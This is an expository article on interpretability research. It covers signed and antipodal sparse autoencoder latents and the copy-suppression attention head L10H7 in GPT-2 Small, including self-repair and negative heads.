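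Dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, although many researchers had suspected that they were a flaw in SAE training. Sun and colleagues took activations from near the end of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace that the dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect. The model may still have only one quantity for each pair of dense latents, which the SAE represents with two latents.

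### When one latent is enough

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out when this happens for the simplest possible data, a single number $x$ that varies from token to token. The SAE in this analysis pays a small penalty for the total activity of its latents. It has a constant $b$, which it can choose freely, and latents that add to or subtract from $b$. With two opposed latents, the reconstruction is

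$$x = b + \text{ReLU}(x - b) - \text{ReLU}(b - x)$$

The total activity of the two latents is $|x - b|$. The value of $b$ that minimizes the average of $|x - b|$ is the median of $x$. If $x$ is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, the median equals that lowest value, so $x$ is never below $b$, the second latent never activates, and one latent is enough. If $x$ is above its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, the best solution has exactly two latents with opposite directions. The proof shows that extra latents never reduce the loss, which answers Dorrell's question of whether a small cluster of very high values might need its own latent.

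For example, a feature that is absent from 30% of tokens and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1 has a median of about 0.29. A single latent with $b = 0$ would have an average activity of 0.35, while two latents with $b$ at the median would have a combined average of about 0.29. One activates when the feature is stronger than 0.29, and the other activates when it is weaker, reaching its maximum when the feature is absent.

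An SAE can learn a latent that activates when something is absent, and this latent has its own top-activating examples. A researcher who looked only at those examples would search for something they all contain, when in fact they all lack the same thing. Comparing dense latents with their opposites before naming them would avoid this mistake.

Dorrell's result fits the finding that antipodal pairs are common among dense latents and less common among sparse ones. It doesn't strictly cover the SAEs in which Sun and colleagues found the pairs, because those SAEs limit the number of active latents rather than their total activity. The theory also implies that neither latent in a pair should be active more than half the time. Dorrell considers this consistent with the evidence, but Sun and colleagues cite earlier reports of latents active on more than 50% of tokens.

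### What dense pairs represent

Sun and colleagues found that in one pair from layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent activates on words that carry much of a sentence's meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". The combined value of another pair, near the end of the model, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Entropy is a single quantity that ranges from low to high, so one signed latent would describe it better than two separate ones.

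Some pairs in the middle layers activate on different topics in different texts. In one text, a latent from layer 12 activated on facts about a casino, and its opposite activated on passages about the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair activated on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions to track which of the current text's topics is active, and that neither latent therefore has a fixed meaning.

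They tested this by steering. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of text, removed the part of its activations in the plane spanned by the two latents, and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in the text. A language model then judged which latent's earlier examples the continuation resembled more. For one pair, when steering changed the judgment, it did so in the intended direction 81.5% of the time, compared with about half for a steering vector with no effect. In the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

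This complicates the three readings of a negative end. Within each text, the two ends of these directions contrast with each other, but a list of extreme examples from many texts would look like a jumble at both ends. A researcher could easily conclude that the directions represent nothing. Sun and colleagues allow that the latents might instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words, and they have explained fewer than half of all dense latents.

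### AbsTopK

A simpler way to represent a signed quantity is to let latents be negative. Zhu and colleagues started from classical sparse coding, which approximates a vector with a few entries of a dictionary. They showed that one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm gives the usual SAE encoders, and that these encoders produce only non-negative values because of a constraint that sparsity doesn't require. Without the constraint, the same derivation gives AbsTopK, which works as follows:

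1. Compute a value for every latent, $u = W^\top x + b_e$, where $W$ and $b_e$ are learned.
2. Keep the $k$ values with the largest absolute size, including their signs, and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining value by its latent's decoder direction, add up the results and add a constant vector.

For $u = (3, -4, 1, -0.5, 2)$ and $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3 and 2, and AbsTopK keeps 3 and -4. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary TopK SAE.

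Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations better than TopK and JumpReLU did with the same number of active latents. They also compared the three methods on six tasks from a standard benchmark, using two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the highest score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. Its advantage was most consistent on the two tasks that test whether removing latents also removes a particular concept.

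AbsTopK also did well at steering. On layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, steering with an AbsTopK latent raised the score on a safety benchmark from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered a general knowledge score from 77.3 to 75.9. Steering with a TopK latent gave scores of 78.2 and 75.2. A direction computed from labeled examples, as the average activation with a concept minus the average without it, gave 80.6 and 75.8. The differences between the three methods are small, but AbsTopK matched the one that needs labels.

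To show that a latent can represent two opposite concepts, Zhu and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman". One latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This is a clear example of a semantic axis, but a single latent found with sentence pairs built around a known contrast can't show how common such latents are.

### Why later studies found worse reconstruction

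Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK and AbsTopK with the same training procedure. They used synthetic data as well as activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error:

| Data | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
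| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |

AbsTopK was much better on the synthetic data and 7% to 8% worse on the real activations. The synthetic features were designed to be positive and negative equally often, so the non-negative SAE would have needed twice as many latents. Real activations may contain few features that take both signs. The SAE that Sun and colleagues studied near the end of Gemma 2 2B has only about 100 dense latents out of 16,384, based on the numbers they report. Merging all of them in pairs into signed latents would free about 50, or 0.3% of the dictionary.

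This explains why AbsTopK might not help on real activations, but not why it would do worse than TopK. An AbsTopK SAE could in principle make every reconstruction that a TopK SAE of the same size can, by using only positive values. If it does worse, either its encoder is selecting the wrong latents or its training has found a worse dictionary.

The encoder is a plausible cause. Suppose a feature is absent, but overlap with other features gives its latent a value of -0.8, while the latent for a feature that is present has a value of 0.6. TopK ignores the -0.8 because it is negative, but AbsTopK ranks by absolute value, so it puts the -0.8 above the 0.6 and may subtract the absent feature. The antipodal code worked because a ReLU discarded this kind of negative interference, which AbsTopK can keep.

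Two experiments support this explanation. Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder of a signed SAE with one that refines its choice of latents over five steps. They also added a penalty that discourages overlap between latents that are active together. The error fell to 0.148 on Pythia-160M and 0.191 on DINOv2, below TopK on both. But they didn't try the new encoder in a non-negative SAE, which might have improved as much.

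In the other experiment, from *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B and compared them at 64 active latents per token. AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance. A non-negative gated SAE, which decides separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, explained 71%. When they gave AbsTopK the gated SAE's encoder and method of computing values, but still selected latents by absolute size, it explained 72%. The encoder therefore mattered more than whether the latents could be negative.

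None of this explains why Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result with the ordinary encoder. Sparsity is unlikely to be the reason. Nelson and colleagues kept 40 latents active in models with 768 dimensions, and Zhu and colleagues kept between 10 and 76 active in GPT-2 small, which also has 768 dimensions. Dictionary size doesn't explain the difference either. Zhu and colleagues used 16 latents per dimension and Nelson and colleagues about five, but signed latents should be more useful in a small dictionary, where space is scarcer.

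Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure explains the difference in results. They trained on 512 million tokens, about four times as many as Zhu and colleagues, and used an extra loss that revives dead latents, meaning those that have stopped activating on any input. A signed latent is less likely to die because it can be selected for a large value of either sign. Wieciech and colleagues found that 74% of the non-negative gated SAE's latents were dead on Pythia-1B's MLP outputs, compared with practically none for AbsTopK. If many of the TopK latents in Zhu and colleagues' comparison had died, AbsTopK would have had more working latents, and the extra loss that Nelson and colleagues used would have removed that advantage. Training both types on the same activations, with and without the extra loss, would test this explanation.

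The two studies also disagree about removing concepts. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK scored lower than TopK on both tasks where it had been most consistent before. Nelson and colleagues point out that one of these tasks removes a concept by setting its latents to zero, which may favor TopK because zero clearly means absence in a TopK latent. In a signed latent, zero lies between two ends that may both have content. However, AbsTopK gave more consistent results when they retrained it from different random starting points, so its latents may be less arbitrary even if its reconstructions are worse.

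### A latent with two thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues' own method, the sign-aware gated SAE, doesn't fix the number of active latents. Each latent measures the projection $t = d \cdot (x - b)$ of the activations onto its decoder direction and stays at zero unless the projection is large enough in either direction. In the simplest version, which they recommend, its value is

$$f = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(gt + m) & \text{if } \alpha t + \beta > \theta \\ -\text{ReLU}(-gt + m) & \text{if } \alpha t + \beta < -\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

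where all the constants are learned. The threshold $\theta$ determines whether the latent is active, but the method doesn't subtract it from the latent's value. This avoids a common problem with sparsity penalties, which tend to make active latents too small.

The researchers tested the method at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. An SAE with 16,384 signed latents explained about as much variance as a gated SAE with 32,768 non-negative latents (from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more), and its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower. Compared with a non-negative SAE of the same size, the signed one was clearly better on MLP outputs, slightly worse on attention outputs and about equal on the residual stream. A larger signed SAE failed badly on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, and they traced this to how it learned its thresholds.

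Signed latents may save space in these results because many features come in opposite pairs, but a signed latent can also save space by combining two features that aren't opposite. Suppose two features never occur together and the cosine of the angle between their directions is $c \le 0$. Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single direction for both loses a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 5% for $c = -0.9$, and 50% for features at right angles. An SAE with too few latents may combine such features despite the loss.

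### Whether the two signs are opposites

To find out what their latents had combined, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 that used both signs. For each latent, they collected 12 passages from the positive side and 12 from the negative and removed all information about which was which. Two language models independently described each set and then judged whether the sets were opposites, related in some other way or unrelated.

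The judges agreed that the two sides were opposites for 2 of the 135 latents on which they reached a consensus, or 1.5%. One of the rare exceptions contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones. For most latents, they judged the two sides unrelated, and other kinds of pairs gave almost the same result:

| Pair of example sets | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two signs of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
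| Two signs of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite latents of a non-negative gated SAE | 63% |
| Sides of two randomly chosen latents | 65% |

By this measure, the positive and negative ends of a latent are no more similar than two random latents. This is the strongest evidence so far that the negative end of an SAE direction usually isn't the semantic opposite of the positive end, and it suggests that the "man" and "woman" latent is an exception.

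The judges probably missed some real relationships, though. They recognized all four clear opposites included as a check, but when both sets came from the same side of a latent, they judged them related only 75% of the time. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the latents. The results also can't establish whether the model itself stores these unrelated features in opposite directions, as in the toy networks, or whether the SAE combined features that the model keeps apart. Measuring the angle between the average activations at the two ends would help distinguish these cases, because the SAE uses the same decoder direction for both ends by design.

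Wieciech and colleagues also set each signed latent to strongly positive and strongly negative values and recorded how the log probability of every possible next token changed. They correlated the two sets of changes and reversed the sign, so a score of 1 means the effects are mirror images. The signed latents averaged 0.83, with a range of 0.52 to 0.97 across the six places. Random directions of the same size scored between -0.35 and -0.49, so pushing them either way disrupted the predictions in similar ways.

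Pairs of nearly opposite latents from the non-negative SAE scored between -0.38 and -0.71. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair doesn't act as a single axis, while a signed latent does. But if two latents had exactly opposite decoder directions, activating one and then the other would move the model along the same line as a signed latent. The low scores suggest that the matched latents weren't close enough to opposite or were pushed by different amounts. Both are more likely for sparse latents, which tend to have lower antipodality scores than dense ones.

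Together, the two results mean that steering with a negative coefficient on a signed latent usually reverses the effect of a positive one on the next token, but the name of the positive end is a poor guide to what the negative end represents. For example, a latent that activates positively on legal language might activate negatively on recipes. Steering with a negative coefficient would make legal words less likely, as intended, but could also make the model write about cooking. It is therefore useful to describe the negative end from its own examples before steering, then check the output for that content as well as for the feature being removed.

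## Copy suppression: an attention head that lowers repeated predictions

The negative end of an SAE latent is often unrelated to its positive end. But the unembedding matrix gives each token a direction whose ends are both easy to interpret, because one raises the token's logit and the other lowers it.

Attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero) mostly lowers logits. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Earlier studies had found that L10H7 lowers the logit of the correct answer in a name-completion task, which seemed to make the model worse. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied the head on ordinary web text and found that its main role is copy suppression, which means lowering the prediction of a token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the context.

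### From "love" to "war"

Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" again, copying it from the context.
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 adds a vector to the residual stream that points away from the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers the logit of "love".

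Without L10H7, the model completes the phrase as "love and love". The head doesn't need any information about "war" to prevent this, because lowering one logit raises the probability of every other token. Some made-up numbers for a vocabulary of three tokens show how:

| Token | Logit before L10H7 | Probability | Logit after L10H7 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.21 |
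| war | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.58 |
| peace | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.21 |

The model's loss on a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Here, the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.55.

To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, a replication of GPT-2's training data, and looked at the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most. These accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, all three steps were visible: one of the ten most likely predictions at the head's input was a token from the context, that token was one of the two the head attended to most, and its logit was one of the ten the head lowered most. They read the predictions at the head's input with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix as if there were no further layers.

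In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" leads earlier layers to predict another "Adobe". Attention head L10H7 suppresses this prediction, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

### Matching a prediction to its earlier occurrence

At each position, an attention head scores the current position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and writes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_s$ is the stream at position $s$, then, leaving out normalization and constants,

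$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_r}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends. The current position supplies the query, and the positions it might attend to supply the keys. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

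If L10H7 does copy suppression, a query that contains the prediction of a token should match a key from that same token. We can check this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Let $u_i$ be the unembedding vector of token $i$, and let $e_j$ be a vector that represents token $j$ at an earlier position. McDougall and colleagues computed

$$A_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$$

for every pair of tokens. Row $i$ contains the scores that each possible earlier token would receive if the model were predicting token $i$. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest score in the row was on the diagonal, where $i = j$.

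For $e_j$ they used the output of the model's first MLP layer, because later layers of GPT-2 Small seem to use that output, rather than the original embedding, to identify tokens. Removing the embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP layer even lowered the loss from 3.047 to 3.044.

L10H7 responds to the token the model is predicting, not to the token at the current position. The researchers tested this because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the high diagonal could also arise if the head just matched similar vectors, which would make it attend to earlier copies of the current token. When they replaced $u_i$ in the query with vectors that represent the current token, the diagonal score's median rank in its row dropped from first to between 64th and 79th, depending on the choice of vectors. L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the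 current token, showed the reverse pattern, with a median rank of 2 for queries that represent the current token and worse than 1,900 for queries that represent a prediction.

### Lowering the matched token

The same approach works for the head's output. If L10H7 puts all its attention on token $j$, it changes the logit of token $i$ by

$$B_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{OV}\, e_j$$

again ignoring normalization. A head that copies has large positive values on the diagonal of $B$. In L10H7 the diagonal is strongly negative. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it, out of about 50,000. For 98.86%, it is among the lowest 5%.

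Real text gave a similar result. In 78.24% of the position pairs where the head's attention was above 10%, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. Many of the tokens the head suppresses least are function words, such as "of", "that" and "their".

The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant, such as a plural, a different capitalization or another form of the same verb. For example, the head can attend to "prisons" and suppress "prison". These variants tend to have similar vectors, but McDougall and colleagues think similarity doesn't fully explain the effect, because the average cosine similarity between the attended token and the most suppressed one was only 0.52.

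### What 76.9% of the head's effect means

The weight calculations show that L10H7 can do copy suppression, but not how much of its behavior on real text consists of it. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It changes the head in two ways:

- For each token the head attends to, it keeps only the part of the output that lies along that token's unembedding direction, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.
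- It replaces the output from each earlier token with an average, except for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position.

In the "love" example, the ablated head can still lower the logit of "love", but it can't do much else. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with and without the ablation. If $\pi$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $\pi'$ is the distribution after an ablation, the KL divergence

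$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

measures how far the ablation has moved the predictions. It is zero if nothing changed. They averaged it over the text for their ablation ($\bar{D}_{CS}$) and for one that replaces the head's whole direct effect with its mean ($\bar{D}_{mean}$), and defined the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains as

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{CS}}{\bar{D}_{mean}} = 0.769$$

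Keeping only copy suppression moves the model's predictions 23.1% as far as removing the head's direct effect does. Making only the first change gives a score of 81.1%, and making only the second gives 95.2%. With both changes, the score is highest, at 88.1%, for the 1% of predictions that removing the head affects most.

The 76.9% figure depends on using KL divergence, which counts helpful and harmful changes alike. When the researchers measured how much of the head's average benefit to the loss remained, the score was 82%. When they measured the absolute change in loss on each token, so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel, the score was only 45%. One reason is that KL divergence is barely affected by changes to very unlikely tokens, while the loss is affected whenever one of those tokens turns out to be correct.

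A score above zero also doesn't prove that a head does copy suppression. The researchers applied the same ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, and many scored above 50% although they aren't negative heads. The ablation leaves enough of an ordinary head intact to preserve much of its effect. L10H7 still had the highest score, but we should compare its 76.9% with the other heads' scores rather than with zero.

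### The unexplained part of the query

The second change keeps the head's real attention weights and only selects which tokens count, so it doesn't test whether the unembedding directions explain how strongly the head attends to each token. To test this, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the query that lies along each earlier token's unembedding direction. Although they left the head's output unrestricted, the score was only 25%. It rose to 61% when they included the directions of related tokens and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

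Something else in the query must therefore matter. We can split the query into a part $q_\parallel$ along the token's unembedding direction and a part $q_\perp$ at right angles to it, and the score splits in the same way:

$$q^\top W_{QK}\, k = q_\parallel^\top W_{QK}\, k + q_\perp^\top W_{QK}\, k$$

In the name-completion task, the largest contributions to L10H7's query came from two heads that copy the correct name. For both heads, the part of the output at right angles to the name's direction contributed slightly more to the attention than the part along it.

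The researchers don't know what the perpendicular part represents. It probably doesn't indicate a separate function, because on web text it mattered most in the same cases where the unembedding direction mattered. Adding more of the name's unembedding direction to the query made the head attend more to the name, so the head does respond to predictions. But a prediction in the residual stream seems to consist of more than its effect on the logits.

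### Effect on loss and calibration

L10H7 is one of the model's 144 attention heads. Removing its direct effect on the logits raised the model's loss by 0.0102 from about 3.03, an increase of about a third of a percent. Removing its effect through later layers raised the loss by only 0.0016, so most of its benefit comes from its direct effect.

This small average combines large effects in both directions. L10H7 raised the loss on individual tokens almost as often as it lowered it. This isn't unusual, since most heads in the last three layers raise the loss on more than a quarter of tokens.

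About half of L10H7's effect through later layers passes through another negative head, L11H10, in the last layer. L11H10 also does copy suppression, so if L10H7 has already lowered the prediction of "love", L11H10 has less left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues blocked L10H7's output from reaching any later layer while keeping its direct effect on the logits. Both heads then suppressed the same token, and the loss rose by 0.0016. When the researchers let L11H10 receive L10H7's output and blocked it only from the other later components, the loss rose by 0.0008.

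Copy suppression also makes the model less confident. Most heads concentrate the probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 and L11H10 spread it out. L10H7 also reduced overconfidence more than any other head, while most heads increased it. A model is overconfident if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct less than 70% of the time. The researchers also write that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, but this is probably a slip, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

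### Why such heads form

The calibration result suggests one reason such a head might develop in training. Once the model is nearly certain of a prediction, more confidence barely lowers the loss if the prediction is right but raises it a lot if it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues treat this as one of three theories. The second is that earlier layers learn a crude rule that words in the context tend to recur, and negative heads correct its errors. The third is that using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding makes the model predict the current token again, which negative heads prevent. The third can't be the whole explanation, because negative heads also exist in models that use separate matrices.

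The order of events in training fits the second theory, that suppression corrects copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked attention heads that lower the prediction of a repeated name during the training of three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were already writing the repeated name to the output before the suppression developed, which made their answers worse. This order doesn't rule out the theory about overconfidence, since a model also has to become confident before it can be overconfident.

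*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a much smaller transformer in which one head copies numbers and another suppresses them. The suppressing head can't be reacting to the copying head's errors, because it has no access to that head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to what the copying head does. Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues define it, requires a response to an earlier prediction, so this may be a different mechanism that produces a similar pattern of weights.

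Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small. In an earlier version of their study, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) repeated the query-key test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three most negative heads in the name-completion task. In the later version, they report copy suppression in Pythia and Llama-2 models with up to 13 billion parameters, although each head has a weaker effect in Llama-2. The larger models may spread copy suppression over more heads.

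The researchers also compared two narrow tests across several families of models: the name-completion task and a test on repeated random sequences, in which some heads lower the prediction of the token that followed last time. Heads that had a strong effect in one test tended to have a strong effect in the other. A head that applies the same general rule in both tests might seem specialized for names or for repeated sequences if we saw it in only one.

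### How copy suppression repairs damage

Copy suppression helps explain why removing an important component sometimes does surprisingly little damage. Later components change their output and make up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a negative head responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If we remove the early head, the negative head has nothing to suppress and its contribution also goes to zero, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The model appears to have replaced 0.7 of the missing 1.0, although no other component has started doing what the early head did.

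The best-studied case is the name-completion task. One prompt mentions John and Mary going to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer is "John", and researchers measure success by the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Three heads called name movers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, copy "John" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three reduced the difference only from 2.57 to 2.29.

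McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the difference before the removal, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The share of the repair that a component $c$ accounts for is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum includes every component after the name movers in layer 9. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. The researchers attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because the two heads' preference for one name over the other depends on the name movers. When they replaced the name movers' output with output that didn't identify the answer, L10H7 and L11H10 attended about equally to both names.

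Much of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which work differently:

| Type of head | While the name movers predict "John" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to "John" and lowers its logit | Attends to "John" less, so lowers it less |
| Backup head | Attends little to "John" | Attends to "John" more and raises its logit |

Both types raise the logit of "John" above what it would be if they had not changed, the negative heads by becoming less active and the backup heads by becoming more active. Gong and colleagues found that the eight known backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they kept the backup heads' outputs fixed at their original values, the logit difference between the two names fell by a further 0.57. They search for backup heads by looking for components whose removal matters more once the name movers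 are gone. Removing a negative head should matter less at that point, so this kind of search would tend to miss it.

### Whether self-repair has one explanation

The 39% is for one task in one small model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text in several families of models. Both had worked on the copy suppression study. They removed single heads and defined self-repair as the part of the change in the correct token's logit that the head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

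$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which scales up what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling made up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest, but they warn that the number is only a rough guide.

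Another part came from a few MLP neurons that, much like L10H7, oppose what an earlier head has written and do so less when that head is removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They point out that removing a component shows only two states, with it and without it, so we can't tell whether a later component switches on after the damage or was responding all along. They instead varied the signal gradually. For the name-completion task, they used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, and moved the output of two name movers along the line between its values on the two prompts. The position on this line, $\lambda$, is 1 for the original output, 0 for the midpoint, which doesn't favor either name, and -1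 for the other prompt's output. They then fitted each later head's contribution to the correct answer with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the head contributes less to the correct answer as the name movers' signal gets stronger. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit fit a straight line with a slope reliably different from zero, and all seven slopes were negative. L10H7 had the steepest, at -0.89, compared with -0.13 for the next. This head already works against the correct answer in the undamaged model, and its effect shrinks in proportion as the signal weakens, with no threshold at which it switches on or off.

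Only L11H10 had a clearly curved response. The researchers traced the curve to L10H7, which changes along with the name movers and passes that change on to L11H10. When they controlled the outputs of both L10H7 and the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost four times as steep. This agrees with the earlier finding that L11H10 has less to suppress when L10H7 has already suppressed the prediction.

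The weights also support the idea that the name movers affect later heads by changing where those heads attend. Heads whose query weights aligned better with the name movers' output had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Key and value weights showed no such relationship. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just ten heads.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair therefore does have one explanation, which is that later components already oppose the signal before anyone removes it. This is convincing for L10H7 but weaker as a general account, because the slope doesn't distinguish between mechanisms. The backup heads also have negative slopes, but they raise the correct name's logit when the signal is weak, while L10H7 lowers it when the signal is strong. A straight line also approximates almost any smooth response well over a small enough range, and the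 researchers acknowledge that the intermediate values they tested show only that the response is smooth. Most of the heads departed from the line outside the range between the two prompts' outputs.

The two studies also disagree about LayerNorm. On a task about true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the changes they examined. LayerNorm's contribution seems to depend on how researchers damage the model, which may account for the difference. Changing a component's output to its value on another prompt, as they did, needn't make the residual stream smaller, while removing the output usually does. In the name-completion task, Gong and colleagues found that most of the backup heads' response remained when they kept LayerNorm's scaling fixed, so the scaling can't explain most of that response.

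Ablation can therefore give a misleading measure of a component's importance. Removing the name movers makes them look almost unnecessary, although they account for most of the undamaged model's performance on the name-completion task. Removing L10H7 would improve performance on that task but raise the loss on ordinary text.

### What a search for high attention would miss

A natural way to interpret L10H7 is to collect the text on which it attends most strongly to an earlier token. The search would have to exclude the first token, because attention heads often put most of their weight there when nothing else matches. It would find many passages like "All's fair in love and", in which the head attends to a word that could plausibly come next.

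These examples would show when the head is active, but they would probably suggest the wrong function, because a head that copies words also attends to a word that could come next. In the name-completion task, L10H7 and the name movers all attend to "John", and you can tell only from their output-value weights that the name movers raise its logit while L10H7 lowers it. Someone who saw only the attention could easily mistake L10H7 for a head that predicts repeated words.

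Searching for text with the lowest attention wouldn't correct this mistake. Attention weights can't be negative, and most pairs of positions in ordinary text have weights close to zero. These pairs have little in common except that the model isn't predicting the earlier token. The head lowers predictions most when its attention is high, just as a neuron with a negative output weight lowers its target most when it is most active.

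High attention also doesn't guarantee a large effect. The head can attend to "of" without lowering that word's logit much, or attend to "prisons" and mainly suppress "prison". The examples also don't show whether the suppression helped, which depends on the word that came next.

A better search would rank text by the head's direct effect on the logit of the token it attends to and look at the most negative values. For L10H7, this would find the same kinds of passages but correctly label them as suppression. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found the sign of a head's effect without ranking any text. It classified heads from their weights and identified L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that suppress the copying of names. This method tests only for relations that researchers choose in advance, so on its own it wouldn't have shown that the heads also suppress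 other words.

SAEs trained on the output of attention layers offer a third approach. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports a family of latents that lower the prediction of an earlier token in the context. These latents are positive when suppression happens, so researchers can find it by looking at their top-activating examples and checking which logits the latents change. A related study, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), examined the ten most prominent latents for each of the model's 144 heads and warns that such a short list can miss a head's less prominent roles.

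## Attention heads that push against the model's answer in other tasks

L10H7 first looked like a harmful head because of a single measurement on the name-completion task, where it lowers "John", the correct answer, relative to "Mary", the repeated name. Researchers have since found heads that work against an answer in tasks about repeated sequences, negation, false statements and forbidden words. These heads do several different things, and whether one counts as negative depends partly on the comparison used.

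### How a head gets the label "negative"

The usual measurement is direct logit attribution. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so if we hold LayerNorm's scale fixed, we can split any logit into one contribution per component. Let $h$ be a head's output at the last position, $s$ the LayerNorm scale, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ the unembedding vectors of two possible answers. The head's contribution to the lead of $a$ over $b$ is

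$$\frac{h \cdot (u_a - u_b)}{s}$$

If this number is negative and $a$ is the correct answer, researchers call the head negative. The choice of the second answer can reverse the sign. Suppose a head changes the logit of "John" by -1.5, "Mary" by -0.5 and "them" by -2.0:

| Comparison | Head's contribution | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "John" over "Mary" | -1.0 | Negative |
| "John" over "them" | +0.5 | Positive |
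| "Mary" over "John" | +1.0 | Positive |

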